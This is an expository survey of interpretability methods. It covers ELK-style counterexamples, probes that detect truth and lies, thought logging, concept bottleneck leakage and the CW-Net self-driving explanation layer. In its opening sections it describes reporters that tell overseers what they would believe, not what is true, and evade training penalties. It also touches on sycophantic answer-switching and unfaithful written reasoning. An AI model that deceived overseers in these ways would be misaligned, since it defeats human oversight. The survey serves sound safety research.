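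*Some thoughts on human abstractions* also reports Collin Burns's argument that some short specification of the truth must exist. In his view, a modest list of correct answers to questions people can't yet answer, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, would separate what is true from what people think is true. The essay replies that even a short specification can involve an enormous amount of computation, so training might never find the network that satisfies it.

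A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, because simulating human reasoning about the training scenes may not take long. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones, since well-chosen harder scenes might slow the simulator down enough for the penalty to work.

Training could also make use of the order in which the predictor works things out. The video comes last, so an honest reporter could answer as soon as the predictor has represented the theft, while a simulator would have to wait for the video. A penalty on using late information should therefore favour honesty. This may fail if a robber tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. At the moment of tampering, the theft is still undecided, but people are already certain to believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon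 as either the diamond's safety or people's belief in it is certain will answer early, and may be wrong.

A translator works with only one predictor, whereas a human simulator works with any predictor that outputs videos. Training could therefore penalise reporters that work with many predictors. But a simulator could avoid this penalty by first checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and outputting nonsense if it isn't. This check is easy to add if the predictor is simple to describe.

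A counterexample in this game only has to be possible, so it rules out a guarantee without showing that the method would usually fail. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. Whether real networks give rise to readings that fail on new cases has to be tested by experiment, and many of the experiments concern truth.

### Whether truth probes carry over to new statements

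A truth probe uses a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an early version failed on sentences containing "not", which suggested that it was detecting something that only correlated with truth in its training data. The paper therefore prioritizes a probe's performance on new kinds of data over its performance on data like its training set.

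In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) built nine sets of statements, each half true and half false, and arranged them by how many steps it takes to check a statement. The simplest set has statements like "The city of Paris is in France". Others negate such a statement, join two of them, or require counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. Three more sets contain arithmetic with one, two or three operations. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, with a separate probe at every layer. The probes are scored in the same way as Kantamneni and colleagues' probes, so guessing gets 0.5.

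Probes for the simplest set were nearly perfect from the fourth layer on, but on the negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, getting almost every one backwards. In the training set, a statement is true whenever the city belongs to the country, so the two always go together, just as people and vests do in the warehouse. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true even though Paris doesn't belong to Australia, and the early probes responded to whether the city and country matched. Probes from the middle layers handled both sets well.

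Even there, probes did worse on harder statements. A probe trained on counting over two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82 on them, so the model did hold the information, but in a direction that training on the shorter lists hadn't found. (With two cities and a count of two, checking each city separately is enough, and the model seems to have used this shortcut.) A probe trained on two-step sums scored under 0.65 on three-step ones. This result is harder to interpret because the activations for true and false three-step sums overlapped so much that no linear probe may have been able to separate them well.

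The best direction for simple facts also changed with the wording of the prompt. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting it, the new direction was almost perpendicular to the old one. Poulis and colleagues caution that their harder statements are also longer, that they never compared the probes with the model's own answers, and that larger models may differ.

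Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used a model about nine times the size, Llama 3.3 70B, and varied the kind of truth rather than the difficulty. Probes carried over well between definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. They failed on two sets of lies, where probes trained on other data scored about 0.55. For one set, the researchers asked the model science questions, then asked again on behalf of an invented expert who had already stated an answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched to the expert's answer. In the other set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie.

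In the case of the invented expert, the model's changed answer may not be a lie. A model that changes its answer for someone with a doctorate in mathematics may be flattering the user, or it may be treating the doctorate as evidence that the user is right. In the second case, a truth probe that does not flag the answer is correct.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the sets together, it did well on all of them. So the model's activations contain a direction that works for every kind of truth they tested, but probes trained on one kind didn't find it. The researchers could also predict almost exactly how well a probe would work on new data by comparing its direction with that of a probe trained on that data. But this requires labelled examples of the new data, and an operator who has those can train on them directly.

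Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, ran a test more relevant to unforeseen cases. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer to a question was right, using seven collections of questions. The probes carried over among three general-knowledge collections, but mostly failed between general knowledge, biology and mathematics. The researchers then trained a probe on six collections and tested it on the seventh. Whichever collection they left out, this probe did substantially worse than one trained on that collection. The two studies used different models and slightly different prediction tasks, but their results are compatible. A varied training set seems to help with the kinds of cases it includes, and much less with others.

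Probes do not always fail on unfamiliar data. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements were better at judging answers to MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, than probes trained on part of MMLU. Simple statements may be clearer examples of truth than exam questions are. Both results involve models with about 8 billion parameters, and an operator cannot tell from either one which kind of new data she will encounter.

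### From concepts to beliefs and goals

Even a probe that identified concepts perfectly in new cases would not show which propositions a system represents or what attitude it takes to them, and an operator needs to know both. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes concepts, such as *person*, from propositions, which are claims that can be true or false, such as "a person is in the aisle". The concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A system can also take different attitudes to the same proposition, such as treating it as a fact, giving it a probability of 20%, supposing it for the sake of argument, or trying to make it true.

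A later version of the robot might plan ahead by working through what could happen at each corner. If its *person* number rose while it did this, an operator would correctly conclude that the robot was representing a person, but would wrongly forecast a stop. The robot would drive on, because it was only calculating what it would do if somebody stepped out.

Chalmers proposes "thought logging", in which one system records another's attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. Someone who had read all the earlier entries could predict the move. Fuller logs would also record the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism that produced it. No log could list every attitude, because a system that believes one claim arguably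 also believes endless trivial consequences of it, so Chalmers suggests logging only active or important ones.

He thinks this will take decades, but he finds parts of it in existing methods. One group of researchers trained three probes, one for names, one for countries and one for which name goes with which country, and combined them to read off claims such as "Greg lives in Italy". This works in miniature worlds with a fixed list of relations. Sparse autoencoders are more open-ended, but they mostly produce single concepts, and some of their features may not be concepts. For example, a feature labelled "sycophancy" is active when a model flatters people, but a model could do that without having a concept of flattery. Models that write out their reasoning produce whole sentences, sometimes with goals and probabilities, but these sentences often misstate or omit what led to the answer.

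Probes for attitudes also run into the labelling problem. A researcher training a probe for "there is a black tile on e4" in the board game Othello can get the labels by looking at the board. To label a system's goal, she would have to infer it from the system's behaviour, and several goals may fit the behaviour she has seen.

Some philosophers deny that AI systems have beliefs or desires, since they may not have minds. Chalmers replies that a looser notion of belief and desire is enough for this purpose. A thermostat represents the current temperature and a target, and both help explain when it turns on the heating. He grants that people can often predict a system's actions better from its algorithm than from its beliefs and goals. But he argues that people can follow an explanation based on beliefs and goals and learn from it why the system acted, whereas the algorithm of a large network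 may be too complex for anyone to understand.

### Interventions, varied data and consistency checks

When two interpretations of a network fit the same recorded data, changing the network directly can sometimes distinguish between them. Chalmers describes an experiment on a network that had learned to play Othello. Researchers could use a probe to determine from the network's activations what was on each square. When they altered the activations to encode a white tile on e4 instead of a black one, the network chose moves that suited a white tile. The activation pattern therefore affected the network's moves and didn't merely correlate with the tile.

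A direction that detects whether statements are true can still fail to strengthen a model's preference for right answers when the model is pushed along it. Ying and colleagues took the direction that worked for every kind of truth and pushed a smaller Llama model along it on 1,024 factual questions. The model's preference for right answers over wrong ones became slightly weaker. Most of the narrower directions, each specific to one kind of data, made it slightly stronger. All the effects were small, but they suggest that the direction most useful for detecting falsehoods of every kind is not one the model uses when it answers.

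In the SmartVault, an engineer could in principle detect a human simulator by changing the predictor's representation of the diamond while holding the predicted video fixed. This would change a direct translator's answer but not a human simulator's. But she would have to know which part of the predictor represents the diamond, which is what she wanted to learn from the reporter.

Varied data is the simplest remedy where people can supply the labels. If the warehouse engineer had used 25 scenes of each combination of person and vest, "it stops for people" would have been right in only 50 of the 100 scenes, and she would have found the problem before the robot reached the hospital. But the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no feature, so ten features make 1,024, and she can vary only the features she thinks of. Ying and colleagues recommend training lie detectors on the most diverse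 data possible, but warn that "coverage is never guaranteed".

Consistency checks can catch a probe's errors without labels. The early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues in effect rated both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. Someone who had never heard of Paris could tell that one of these must be wrong. The check is less effective against a human simulator, because a person fooled by the camera may hold false beliefs that are consistent with each other.

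Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest comparing answers across situations. Suppose two scenes involve nearly the same actions and tampering, but in one of them a fake screen in front of the camera later tears. A human simulator reports tampering only where the tear reveals it, and the difference between its answers looks suspicious. Their counterexample is a reporter that computes which answers would look consistent to the people checking and gives those. They consider this argument far from conclusive. The reporter would have no information about which other scenes the checkers were considering, so giving consistent answers could take more computation than translating honestly.

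## Making a system decide through named concepts

A probe can find the concept *person* in a driving network even when the network's decision to brake depends on something else. Engineers can avoid this problem by designing the network to compute every decision only from a short list of named concepts. They then don't need to test whether anything outside the list affects braking. But they have to choose the list in advance, and they still have to make sure that the value computed for each concept measures what its name suggests.

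### Concept bottleneck models

Koh and colleagues (2020) gave this design its usual name in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept bottleneck model has two stages. The first, *g*, turns an input *x* into a list of concept values, *ĉ*, and the second, *f*, turns that list into an output, *ŷ*:

*ĉ* = *g*(*x*)

*ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

For the warehouse robot, *x* is a camera image and *ŷ* is the braking command. The list might read *person* 0.95, *forklift* 0.02 and *crate* 0.60, where each value is the estimated probability that the concept is present. The second stage can be as simple as a weighted sum in which people and forklifts count towards braking and crates don't.

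Barbiero and colleagues call an output conditionally interpretable, given a set of variables, if the rest of the input adds no information about the output once those variables are known. A bottleneck has this property by construction, which makes the design attractive. If two images produce the same list of values, the robot brakes identically for both, whatever else is in them. However, this guarantee applies only to the exact values, such as 0.95, and not to the yes-or-no facts that people read into them.

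Training requires a label for every concept in every image, as well as the correct output. Koh and colleagues describe three ways to use these labels.

- **Independent training.** The engineer trains *g* to predict the concept labels from the images. Separately, she trains *f* to predict the output from the correct labels, so *f* never receives the values that *g* produces until the system is in use.
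- **Sequential training.** She trains *g* first and freezes it, then trains *f* on the values that *g* produces.
- **Joint training.** She trains both stages at once to minimise *L*(output) + *λL*(concepts), where each *L* is an error and *λ* sets how much the concept error counts.

Suppose that in dim light *g* gives people a value of only 0.4. With sequential training, *f* can learn to brake at 0.4. With independent training, *f* may treat 0.4 as an empty aisle, because it was trained only on zeros and ones. Joint training can adjust both stages to suit each other, but it also lets the engineer sacrifice the meaning of the concepts for better braking. If *λ* is zero, training doesn't tie the values to the named concepts, and the result is an ordinary network.

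None of the three schemes would have saved the visitor in the grey jacket if the engineer had trained the model on the original warehouse footage, because a first stage that detected vests would still have matched every *person* label in that footage. Unlike people watching an ordinary network, however, the operators might see *person* at 3% on the display as the visitor walked in, and anyone who could also see her would know that something was wrong.

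A person who notices such a mistake can correct it. If an engineer changes *person* from 0.03 to 1, the second stage recalculates, and the robot brakes. Koh and colleagues tested their models on grading arthritis in knee X-rays, with concepts such as bone spurs, and on identifying birds, with concepts such as wing colour. A radiologist who sees a bone spur that the model missed can enter it and get a revised grade. The correction applies only to that X-ray, because it does not change the model's weights. Radiologists have time to make such corrections, but the driver of a moving car usually does not.

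People can also correct concept values to predict what the system would do in a situation that has not occurred. An engineer can set *person* to 1 and *forklift* to 0 and read the resulting braking command without sending anyone into the aisle. This forecast is reliable for the second stage, but whether the robot will brake for an actual person still depends on the concept values the first stage computes from the image.

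### When the "pedestrian" number also encodes the weather

Imagine a delivery robot that drives outdoors and has only one concept, *pedestrian*. It should brake 10 metres before a pedestrian on a dry road and 20 metres before one on a wet road, where its wheels slip. The first stage outputs the following values.

| Situation | "Pedestrian" value | Value after thresholding | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
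| Pedestrian, dry road | 0.9 | 1 | Brake at 10 metres |
| Pedestrian, wet road | 0.6 | 1 | Brake at 20 metres |
| Nobody on the road | 0.1 | 0 | Drive on |

If the engineer counts any value above 0.5 as "yes", the concept prediction is right every time. But the second stage receives the value itself, and it can learn that 0.9 means a pedestrian in dry weather and 0.6 means a pedestrian in rain. It then brakes correctly in all three situations, even though the road surface isn't on the list of concepts. This is called concept leakage, which Marconato and colleagues defined formally.

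The leak can arise by accident when raindrops blur the camera image. The first stage becomes less certain, and a second stage trained on its values learns the pattern. Joint training can also create the leak, because lowering the value in rain adds little error. With the usual logarithmic measure, a correct "yes" has an error of 0.11 at a value of 0.9 and 0.51 at 0.6. If knowing the weather reduces the braking error in each rainy scene by more than *λ* times the difference of 0.40, training will favour the leak.

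An operator who doesn't know about the leak will make bad forecasts. She sees "pedestrian 60%", takes it to mean that the robot is unsure, and expects it to brake late, but it brakes earlier than usual. If she corrects the value to 1, the robot can't stop in time, because the second stage treats high values as a sign of dry weather and waits until the robot is 10 metres away to brake.

The simplest remedy is thresholding, which replaces every value above 0.5 with 1 and the others with 0. Both kinds of pedestrian scene then give the second stage the same input, so the robot loses the weather signal and its benefit. If 80 of every 100 pedestrian scenes are dry, the robot can match the correct braking distance in at most 80 of them, whereas the leaky model matched all 100. Reaching 80 requires always braking at 10 metres, which is dangerous in the other 20 scenes. Always braking at 20 metres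 is safe but matches only those 20. Thresholding also complicates training, because a small change in *g*'s weights usually leaves a thresholded value unchanged and so doesn't show which way to adjust them. The engineer has to train the stages separately or use an approximation.

Independent training loses the same information for a different reason. The second stage learns only from labels of 0 or 1, so it cannot learn what a value like 0.6 implies about the road.

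A better remedy in this case is to add *wet road* to the list. The robot could then brake correctly in all 100 scenes, and the operator could see why. But somebody has to realise that the road surface matters and then label it in every training image. When nobody can name the missing concept, engineers sometimes add a side channel, a few unnamed numbers that bypass the list. This recovers accuracy but brings back the original problem, because part of each decision now depends on numbers that people can't read.

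Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) combined several of these ideas in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They kept the concepts strictly yes-or-no, let the prediction of one concept depend on the others, and added a side channel for information the concepts left out. Their models came close to the accuracy of leaky ones and responded much better to corrections. Strict yes-or-no values make leakage harder but don't rule it out. Ten concepts have 1,024 possible combinations, and a model could pass on other information by using combinations that never occur in reality, such as *empty road* together with *pedestrian*.

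### A concept layer for a car that already drives

Training a bottleneck model from scratch is unattractive to a company whose existing network drives well. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which adds a bottleneck to an existing network instead. Two of the paper's nine authors worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and seven at Motional, a company that develops self-driving cars. The paper appeared as a preprint in November 2024, and *Nature* published a later version on 2 September 2026.

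CW-Net changes only the car's planner, the part that chooses a path. A separate perception system first turns the sensor data into a description of the scene, *s*, which lists the car, other road users, the map and the route. The planner receives this description rather than camera images. The original planner then works in four steps.

1. A trajectory generator, *G*, proposes *k* candidate paths, *τ*₁ to *τ*ₖ.
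2. A scene encoder, *H*, turns the scene into a vector, *h*.
3. A second encoder, *E*, combines *h* with each candidate path *τ*ᵢ to produce a vector *z*ᵢ for that path.
4. A reward layer, *R*, turns each *z*ᵢ into a single number, *r*ᵢ, which estimates how closely the path resembles what a human driver would do.

The planner picks the path with the highest reward, and the car follows it. Kenny and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring people's apparent goals from their choices, to train the planner on 80 hours of expert driving.

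The vectors *z*ᵢ have no names attached, so a driver who looked at them would learn nothing. CW-Net removes the last layer, *R*, and puts two new ones in its place. The first is a concept classifier, *C*, which turns *z*ᵢ into scores for types of driving situation, such as "close to another vehicle", "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second is a new reward layer, *R*′, which receives only those scores:

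*r*′ᵢ = *R*′(*C*(*z*ᵢ))

The car again follows the path with the highest reward. A dashboard shows the concept scores of that path as percentages.

The generator and both encoders stay frozen, so training adjusts only *C* and *R*′. Labels for the type of situation train the concept classifier, and MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* puts the size of this dataset at 130 million example scenes, each with several labelled concepts. Training also penalises CW-Net for giving a low probability to the candidate path that the original planner picked in each scene. CW-Net therefore learns to copy the original planner, including its faults. This is useful because a driver needs to anticipate how this car behaves.

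Kenny and colleagues first compared the two planners in simulation on nuPlan, a large public benchmark for driving. The original planner was competitive with the leading entries, though somewhat weak at setting off from a standstill. CW-Net scored within 1% of it on every driving measure. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), which one of the *Nature* paper's two senior authors published alongside it, also gives a difference of under 1%. The two planners may still choose different paths in individual scenes, since differences in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals.

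CW-Net was much worse at identifying situations. In the 2024 preprint, the classifier's precision, the share of the concepts it reported that were actually present, was 23%. Its recall, the share of present concepts that it reported, was 77%. The F1 score, which combines the two and reaches 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.31. The supplementary results of the *Nature* paper still show errors in classifying concepts, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

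### Parked cars, a traffic cone and a cyclist

Kenny and colleagues then put CW-Net in one of Motional's cars and tested it on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel with the dashboard in view, and an engineer and a researcher rode along. The tests used an early experimental planner that, as Tomov acknowledges, had notable gaps, so there were faults for the explanations to reveal.

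In the first case, the car kept stopping shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver assumed the zone was the reason, but the dashboard showed a high value for "close to another vehicle", and cars were parked beside the road. The driver steered away from them by hand and switched self-driving back on. The concept's value fell, and the car moved off. A relationship that Kenny and colleagues fitted between this concept and the car's speed across their tests also predicted these stops and starts.

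This was a good way to check a guess, but it was weak evidence about CW-Net. The test used a variant in which the concept classifier ran alongside the original planner and did not influence the driving, so its output was closer to a probe's than to a bottleneck's. Moving the car also changed its position relative to both the zone and the parked cars. Moving the parked cars instead would have separated the two explanations better.

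In the second case, the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But shortly before each stop, the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked, although there was no vehicle ahead. When Kenny and colleagues removed the cone, the car stopped at the same place, and the concept's value and the car's speed followed nearly the same course as before. To compare the two runs, they stretched the recordings in time so that they lined up and measured the distance between them. The distance was 1.12 for the concept's value and 1.6 for the speed, compared with an average of over 200 for randomly chosen events.

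Removing the cone shows that the car would have stopped without it, but not that "approaching stopped vehicle" made the car stop, because the concept's score and the stop could both have been responses to something else at that spot. The evidence for the concept is that CW-Net's reward layer receives only concept scores and that, across the tests, the car tended to slow down when this concept's score rose above 0.5. An engineer could test it more directly by holding that one score down as the car approached the spot and checking whether the planner still chose to stop.

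Even in the main design, the concept scores can't explain every stop, because the reward layer can only choose among the candidate paths it receives. If all of those paths include braking, the car will brake whatever the scores are.

In the most instructive tests, the driver approached a cyclist, who might be crossing, swaying or standing still, and switched on self-driving at a speed that felt safe. The car stopped for the cyclist every time, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. As the tests went on, the driver noticed the low value and became more careful, switching on self-driving at lower speeds.

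A later analysis found the cause. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists, so it chose paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate, rule-based safety system had overruled the planner each time and stopped the car. The driver had been right to be more careful. (In their conclusion, Kenny and colleagues also suggest that there may have been too few training scenes with cyclists, or that the training error they used was badly suited to rare concepts. More scenes would have done little for a planner that couldn't receive information about cyclists.)

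The cyclist tests don't quite show that CW-Net helped the driver predict the car's behaviour in surprising situations, though MIT News presents them as an example of this. Before looking at the dashboard, the driver predicted that the car would stop for the cyclist, and it did every time. A driver who predicted a collision because of the dashboard would have been wrong every time. The driver instead learned that the correct prediction came true for a reason that might not hold elsewhere, which is what the warehouse robot's operators didn't know about the vests. This knowledge would improve predictions only where the safety system doesn't step in or steps in too late.

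A low score for a cyclist could also mean either that the planner doesn't take cyclists into account or that the classifier failed to label a cyclist the planner had registered. In the second case, the cyclist might still affect the driving through another concept's score. The two problems need different repairs, and the planner's inputs had to be examined to find out which one had occurred.

### How far the displayed concepts explain the driving

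Kenny and colleagues describe CW-Net's explanations as causally faithful, meaning that its decisions actually depend on the concepts it names. Tomov puts it more strongly: "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". He contrasts CW-Net with systems that produce fluent explanations after the event, which may be easy to understand but wrong.

Tomov's sentence is false as a statement about the car. In the cyclist tests in the same article, the car braked because a safety system outside the network intervened. A claim about how CW-Net chooses between candidate paths is much easier to defend. In the main version of the design, two paths with the same concept scores must get the same reward, so nothing else in the scene can affect the choice between them. This is an advantage over a probe, which offers no such guarantee.

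Low precision does not by itself undermine this narrower claim, because precision measures how well the concept matches the road, not how faithfully it reflects the car's decision. At the traffic cone, "approaching stopped vehicle" was wrong about the road but still useful to the driver, because the planner acted on it. Anyone predicting what the car will do needs to know about its false alarms as much as its correct detections.

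But low precision casts doubt on the name. If a score rises mostly when there is no stopped vehicle ahead, it may stand for something broader, such as a situation in which experts tend to slow down. Training could produce such a score, because it would partly match the labels and also help to copy the original planner. Kenny and colleagues say that the car incorrectly detected a stopped vehicle near the cone. But it may have correctly registered that the place resembled others where drivers stop, and the score's label may have been misleading. The two interpretations lead to different forecasts. A driver who thinks the car has detected a nonexistent vehicle would expect it to change lanes to get round that vehicle if it could, while one who thinks the score is a general signal to slow down would not. CW-Net can't show which interpretation is right because, as Kenny and colleagues acknowledge,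 it can't explain why the planner classifies a scene as a certain type. Their earlier design, the prototype-wrapper network, compared each scene with specific past examples, and they suggest combining the two designs.

The scores also seem to contain more information than their names suggest. The labels describe situations, and all the candidate paths begin in the same situation. If the scores depended only on that situation, they would be the same for every candidate. The reward layer would then give every candidate the same reward, and the car would have no basis for choosing between them. Yet CW-Net drives about as well as the original planner, so its scores must differ between candidates in ways that carry information about the paths.

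Some of this information fits the names. A path that continues down the road can bring the car closer to another vehicle than one that stops, so it can reasonably score higher on "close to another vehicle." Names like these seem less able to cover everything that makes a path resemble human driving, such as smooth steering. If the scores also carry information the names don't cover, that is leakage, like the weather information in the "pedestrian" number. Kenny and colleagues' results are consistent with such leakage, because the driving hardly suffered even though the classifier was often wrong about the situation. But they don't prove it, since most of the classifier's mistakes may not have affected the choice of path.

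Another difficulty is that the dashboard shows only the chosen path's scores, while the choice depends on how they compare with the other candidates' scores. Suppose the planner is choosing between stopping and driving on, and the reward layer adds up weighted scores.

| Concept | Score if the car stops | Score if it drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Close to another vehicle | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Approaching stopped vehicle | 0.35 | 0.05 |
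| Close to cyclist | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The car stops, and the dashboard shows the left-hand column. The driver sees 72% next to "close to another vehicle" and wrongly concludes that this is why the car stopped. That concept adds the same amount to both rewards, so it has no effect on the choice, which depends entirely on "approaching stopped vehicle". Every number on the dashboard is faithful, but showing the differences between the chosen path and the runner-up would avoid this mistake.

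Percentages can also hide differences that the reward layer uses. In the preprint's notation, the reward layer receives the classifier's raw scores, which can be any number, and a separate step converts them into percentages. With the softmax, one of the conversions mentioned, the percentages add up to 100, and raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. Raw scores of 5, 4 and 3 give the same percentages, so a reward layer could treat the two sets very differently while the dashboard showed no change. There is no evidence that CW-Net's reward layer does this, but the guarantee of faithfulness applies to the raw scores, and the driver sees only the percentages.

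### From agreeing with an explanation to forecasting

All three track cases involved one driver, with a researcher in the car. To find out whether other people would respond the same way, Kenny and colleagues ran an online study with 120 participants for the 2024 preprint. Each participant followed the three cases from the driver's position and saw the driver's first guess, such as that the car had stopped because of the cone. One group then saw CW-Net's explanation, while the control group saw a generic one so that both groups had about the same amount to take in. Everyone rated how far they agreed with the driver's guess.

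Participants rated how much they agreed with a mistaken explanation of why the car stopped. The group that saw CW-Net's explanations gave an average rating of 3.37, against 5.46 in the control group, a large difference of about 1.6 times the typical spread of ratings within the groups. But people who read that the car stopped because it detected a stopped vehicle would be expected to agree less that it stopped because of a cone. A confident but false explanation might have lowered the ratings as much. The participants didn't have to say what the car would do next, so the study doesn't show that they could have predicted it.

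The *Nature* paper reports studies that measured how well people predicted the car's behaviour. According to The Rundown, one online study tested whether the explanations helped nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts anticipate what the car would do. Another compared CW-Net's concepts with information about the car's speed and steering, and analysed 99 participants after excluding people who failed attention checks. Participants who saw the concepts predicted the car's behaviour better, including during surprising events. MIT News also describes the improvement as significant, though neither account says how large it was.

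Comparing the concepts with speed and steering is a much harder test than comparing them with a generic explanation. Speed and steering are useful for predicting the next second or so, since a car that is already slowing down will probably keep slowing down. If the concepts still helped, people must have learned something from them that they could not learn from the car's current movement.

The recordings used in the 99-person study complicate this result. Motional made them on public roads in Las Vegas while a person was driving, so concepts inside the planner couldn't have caused the car's movements. If participants were predicting those movements, their success shows that the concepts summarize what is happening on the road well, perhaps because they draw attention to a stopped vehicle that a viewer might have missed. That would be useful to a passenger, but a display that listed nearby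 hazards, with no connection to the planner, might do the same. The result bears on whether faithful explanations help people predict the machine only if participants were predicting the path the planner would have chosen.

In the track tests with the cone and the cyclist, CW-Net was in control except when the safety system overruled it, but the evidence about people comes from one driver's reactions. The Rundown gives no figures for crashes avoided and calls it an open question whether the system reduces crashes.

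Even a correct explanation helps only if the driver understands it in time. As of September 2026, according to The Rundown, the project's web page described CW-Net as a proof of concept that its developers had tested with one type of planner in a limited range of situations. The page also said that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages and that a display for everyday use must not distract them. In the cyclist tests, the driver grew cautious over repeated approaches to the same hazard on a closed course. A driver on an ordinary road would have much less time.

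## Training a machine's representation to fit people's

A concept bottleneck makes a network's decisions depend on a fixed list of named concepts. Engineers can instead train the network's internal representation, without naming its parts, to group situations much as people do. This avoids listing every concept in advance, but it requires data on how people group situations, which takes people's time to collect.

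### What a robot should learn from its user

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, reviewed more than 100 papers on robot learning and found little work that addresses this match directly. In one of their examples, a robot carries a mug of coffee, and its user cares about how efficiently it moves, which way up it holds the mug and how close it comes to her belongings. The review sets out four criteria that the robot's representation should meet.

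1. It captures everything about the task that matters to the person.
2. It leaves out everything else, so that the robot doesn't come to rely on accidental cues.
3. People can teach it with little time and effort.
4. People can understand it.

Bobu and colleagues turn these criteria into an optimisation problem. In a situation *s*, the robot has a list of numbers, *r*(*s*), and the person has her own, *p*(*s*), for the things she cares about. The best robot representation is the one with the highest score

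*ψ* = −min over *F* of Σ ‖*F**r*(*s*) − *p*(*s*)‖² − *λd*

*F* is a table of weights that translates the robot's numbers into the person's. The first term, which covers the first criterion, is the squared error of the best translation, summed over all situations. In the second term, *d* is how many numbers the robot uses and *λ* is the penalty for each, which discourages irrelevant ones. *F* is limited to weighted sums because people can teach them with far fewer examples than arbitrary functions. The fourth criterion has no term of its own, but Bobu and colleagues argue that a robot with a good translation can show people the translated values.

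Suppose the user cares only about the mug's tilt, *t*, and its distance from her laptop, *a*. A robot that stores *a* + *t* and *a* − *t* has a perfect translation, since half the sum of these numbers is *a* and half their difference is *t*. Each number on its own would fail Marconato and colleagues' condition against mixing, because it combines *a* and *t*. A robot that stores raw camera images may have all the information, but it must store millions of numbers, and no weighted sum of pixels is likely to give the tilt.

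Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because it sums over every possible situation and *p*(*s*) is in a person's mind. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no practical way to solve the problem. In the warehouse, the engineer could add up the error only over scenes she had recorded, and in those scenes a vest detector would translate perfectly into *person*.

Different kinds of human input can approximate the solution, each with different drawbacks. Demonstrations require the least effort from the designer. A person carries the mug, and the robot learns to imitate her. But a robot that learns directly from camera images may need thousands of demonstrations of each task, and it can still learn to rely on an accidental cue. Naming features takes more thought, because a designer must decide which ones matter, such as distance from the table, and people must label examples of them.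 Later tasks then need much less data, and people can understand the result, but nobody can list everything that users may care about.

With similarity judgements, a person says which of the robot's movements are alike, and training brings the vectors for those movements closer together. She doesn't have to name what the movements have in common, and the resulting representation can be used for several tasks. But the numbers in the vectors are harder to interpret, and if she gives too few judgements, the representation may leave out something that matters to her.

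The few studies that measured the match support this view. In one that Bobu and colleagues describe, features that people taught one at a time had a third of the error of raw observations, but the advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy. In another, vectors trained with human supervision usually matched people better than vectors trained without it, but they also did badly when there was little supervision.

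### Networks that use a partner's notation

*Latent Space Alignment Using Adversarially Guided Self-Play*, by Tucker, Zhou and Shah, is about matching the latent spaces of two teammates, the spaces in which their internal vectors lie. Each teammate has an encoder, which turns an input into a vector, and a classifier, which turns the vector into an answer. The paper introduces the problem with the example of a firefighter who arrives at a burning building and asks a resident where the entrance is. The resident sketches the floor plan on a napkin and marks the entrance with an X, which is useful only if they both agree which way is north.

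Two measures assess how well the partners' representations match. The semantic measure is the average squared distance between the two encoders' vectors for the same input, divided by the average for randomly paired inputs. Because nobody can read a person's vectors directly, there is also a pragmatic measure, which connects each partner's encoder to the other's classifier and counts how often the combination gives the right answer.

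Training a new network for an existing partner requires only a few inputs paired with the partner's vectors for them, sometimes as few as eight. It also uses vectors from the partner without the matching inputs. A second network, the adversary, learns to distinguish these from the new network's vectors, and training rewards the new network when the adversary gets it wrong. This rules out many possible ways of encoding the inputs, and the paired examples then determine what each vector represents. Similarly, a firefighter who sees a line that runs through walls knows he has misread the sketch, even if he doesn't know where the resident meant to send him.

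For human partners, Tucker and colleagues designed the notation themselves. In one version, the network placed each picture of a handwritten digit on a plane, in ten clusters arranged like a telephone keypad. Online workers saw some examples and then had to identify a digit from the position of its point. They were right 52% of the time, though this figure is based on only 50 answers. With networks trained by other methods, they were right 24% to 33% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. In the reverse test, workers looked at a digit and clicked where they thought it belonged on the plane, and the network named the digit correctly from 70% of these clicks.

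Another task involved hands reaching for one of eight places to put a bolt. People did best with rough sketches of the hand's path when they chose an encoding for the network (63% right, against 20% for points on a plane), but they did better with points when they read the network's encoding (53%, against 36% for sketches). Tucker and colleagues suggest that people do best when their half of the work needs less calculation.

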